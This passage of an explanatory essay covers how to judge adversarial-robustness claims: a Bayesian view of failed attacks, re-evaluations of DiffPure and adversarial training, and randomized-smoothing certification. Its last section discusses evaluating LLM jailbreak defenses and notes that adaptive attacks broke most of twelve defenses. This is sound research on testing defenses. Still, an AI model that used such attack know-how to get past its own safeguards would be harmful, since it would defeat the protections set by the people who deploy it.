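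By this standard, DiffPure's 70.64% was unsupported once Lee and Kim showed that the adjoint gradients were unreliable. They also found new adversarial examples, but they didn't need to. Showing that an evaluation is flawed doesn't show that the defense isn't robust, just as a theorem with a faulty proof may still be true.

The obvious objection is that no evaluation by attack can meet the standard of a proof. Unlike a correct proof, which settles its theorem, even an error-free evaluation can miss an adversarial example. If designers had to rule out every possible attack, they could never publish an empirical defense, including adversarial training.

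The objection is right about certainty. But the theorem comparison can still say who owes an argument, if one accepts evidence that comes in degrees. Let *p* be the share of claims of this kind that are true, and *d* the chance that the attack would have found the problem if the claim were false. If the attack fails, the probability that the claim is true is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-d)}$$

Suppose one in five robustness claims is true. Surviving a weak attack that would catch 30% of false claims raises the probability that a claim is true from 20% to only 26%. Surviving an attack that would catch 95% raises it to 83%. Nobody knows these numbers for a real defense, but the formula implies that evaluators should work on increasing *d*, the probability that the attack catches a false claim. Surviving an attack is weak evidence of robustness unless there is a reason to believe that *d* is high,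 and calling the attack adaptive is not such a reason.

### What makes a failed attack more convincing

Tramèr and colleagues faced this question in 2020, when their attack on the generative version of Asymmetrical Adversarial Training lowered its accuracy to 37% but no further. They cited standard sanity checks among their reasons for trusting that number. The defense also trains on attacked images, which was a known reason to expect some robustness. The checks are more useful here than in the designers' original evaluation because Tramèr and colleagues had already corrected the attack's objective.

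Attacks by outsiders increase *d* because outsiders have no stake in the defense and are likely to make different mistakes. DiffPure's designers, then Lee and Kim, then later teams each overlooked something that another team noticed. Outsiders' attacks also need checking, and Fort found that the first attack on his defense exceeded its budget. Such corrections depend on released code and trained models, since many of the errors described here were in the software and would not have appeared in a written description of the attack.

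A defense can also stay unbroken for years because nobody has seriously attacked it. The 2026 survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* lists DiffuseDef and MaskPure as the two main diffusion-based defenses for text, and finds no published adaptive attack that has broken either one. It describes adapting the attacks on image purifiers to text as straightforward but not yet done.

Simple defenses are easier to trust because they have fewer parts that could hamper an attack. An evaluator can make many more mistakes when attacking a randomized loop of dozens of steps than when attacking a single pass through a network. Slow defenses are also harder to trust. If each gradient takes minutes, attackers will use fewer steps, random draws and images, and robust accuracy will look higher.

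### The record of adversarial training

Adversarial training has all of these advantages. The trained model is an ordinary network with usable gradients, its code and weights are public, and hundreds of researchers have attacked it. Between the 2018 re-evaluation and AutoAttack in 2020, better attacks lowered the accuracy under attack of Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model by only about three points, from 47% to 44%. In 2022 Zimmermann and colleagues wrote that only adversarial training and its variants had held up over time.

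Later variants have improved on the 47%, mostly with larger networks and more training images. For networks of one size trained without extra data, the best figures Nie and colleagues listed rose from 59.18% for a 2020 method to 65.24% for a 2021 one. By 2024, the leading model on RobustBench had reached 73.71%.

Defenses that include adversarial training can still be broken, as adversarial interpolation training and k-Winners-Take-All were. The version that has lasted is plain adversarial training, which trains against a strong attack and adds nothing that obstructs gradients.

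Adversarial training also protects mostly against the threat model used in training. In results that Nie and colleagues cite, a network trained against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 kept 49.0% accuracy under such changes, but 19.2% under ℓ2 changes of size 1 and 4.8% under slight spatial distortions. A network trained on the distortions kept 53.9% accuracy under them and 0.1% under ℓ∞ changes. Eight years of failed attacks are therefore good evidence of robustness under one perturbation budget, but little evidence of robustness under others.

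### Certification by randomized smoothing

A certified defense comes with a proof that no change to the input within a given budget can alter the model's answer, so the guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has thought of. The most widely applicable method is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019.

It starts with any classifier *f* and builds a new one, *g*. To classify an image, *g* adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ many times, runs *f* on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Suppose that *f* gives the winning label to a share *p* of all noisy copies. An attacker who moves the image by a distance *r* in ℓ2 norm shifts the cloud of noisy copies by *r*. The old and new clouds overlap, so the share can't drop arbitrarily far. In the worst case it becomes

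$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The label can't change while this share is above one half, which is true for every *r* smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For example, let σ be 0.5 and *p* be 90%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so no change smaller than 0.64 can alter the label. A change of 0.3 could not reduce the share below 75%. The argument doesn't depend on gradients or on how *f* works, so gradient masking is irrelevant.

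The guarantee applies to *g*, not to *f*. One can only estimate *p* from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds with high probability, typically 99.9%, and the number of copies limits the radius. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ. More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to classify.

Each image gets its own radius, and *g* abstains if no label clearly wins. The certificate guarantees that the label is stable within that radius, but the label may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that *g* labels correctly with a radius at least as large as the budget. This share is a lower bound on the robustness of *g*, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

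Randomized smoothing can use the same ingredients as DiffPure. In 2023, Carlini, Tramèr and others used a diffusion model to denoise each copy in a single step before an ordinary classifier labeled it. They certified about 65% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An adversarially trained network in the tables of Nie and colleagues kept 81.44% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget. Because these are different models, the gap of about 16 points may come partly from real robustness that the proof can't capture, partly from the certified model being weaker, and partly from adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses.

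The gap is harder to close for the ℓ∞ budget used in most of the evaluations above. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a total change of 1.74 in ℓ2 norm, but a certificate for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers only ℓ∞ changes of up to about 2.3/255. Kassis and colleagues add that certification takes thousands of noisy copies per image and doesn't cover imperceptible changes larger than the certified radius, such as their smooth changes to neighboring pixels. Majority voting over ten purified copies resembles smoothing, but ten copies are too few for a useful guarantee.

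### Claims without a budget

Both kinds of bound need a precise set of permitted changes and a precise definition of a wrong answer, and image classification has both. Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr argued in a 2025 position paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, that research on large language models often has neither. They also argued that the problems have become harder to solve and evaluate, after a decade of slow progress even on robustness to small changes to images.

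A jailbreak attacker may write any prompt of any length, so there is no small ball around an original input to search or certify. Judging whether an answer is harmful is harder than recognizing a wrong label, and evaluators often leave it to another model that can be wrong. Because text consists of discrete tokens, no equivalent of PGD works as reliably on it as PGD does on images. An attack on a language model can therefore be recorded as a failure because the search was poor or because the judge missed a success.

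One can dispute how much of the position paper's pessimistic conclusion follows. A successful attack is still convincing when the harm is obvious, and the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues published later in 2025 broke most of the twelve defenses they targeted. The main difficulty is interpreting failed attacks. For image classifiers, a planted adversarial example or a certificate can show how much a failure means, but neither has a general counterpart yet for open-ended language tasks.
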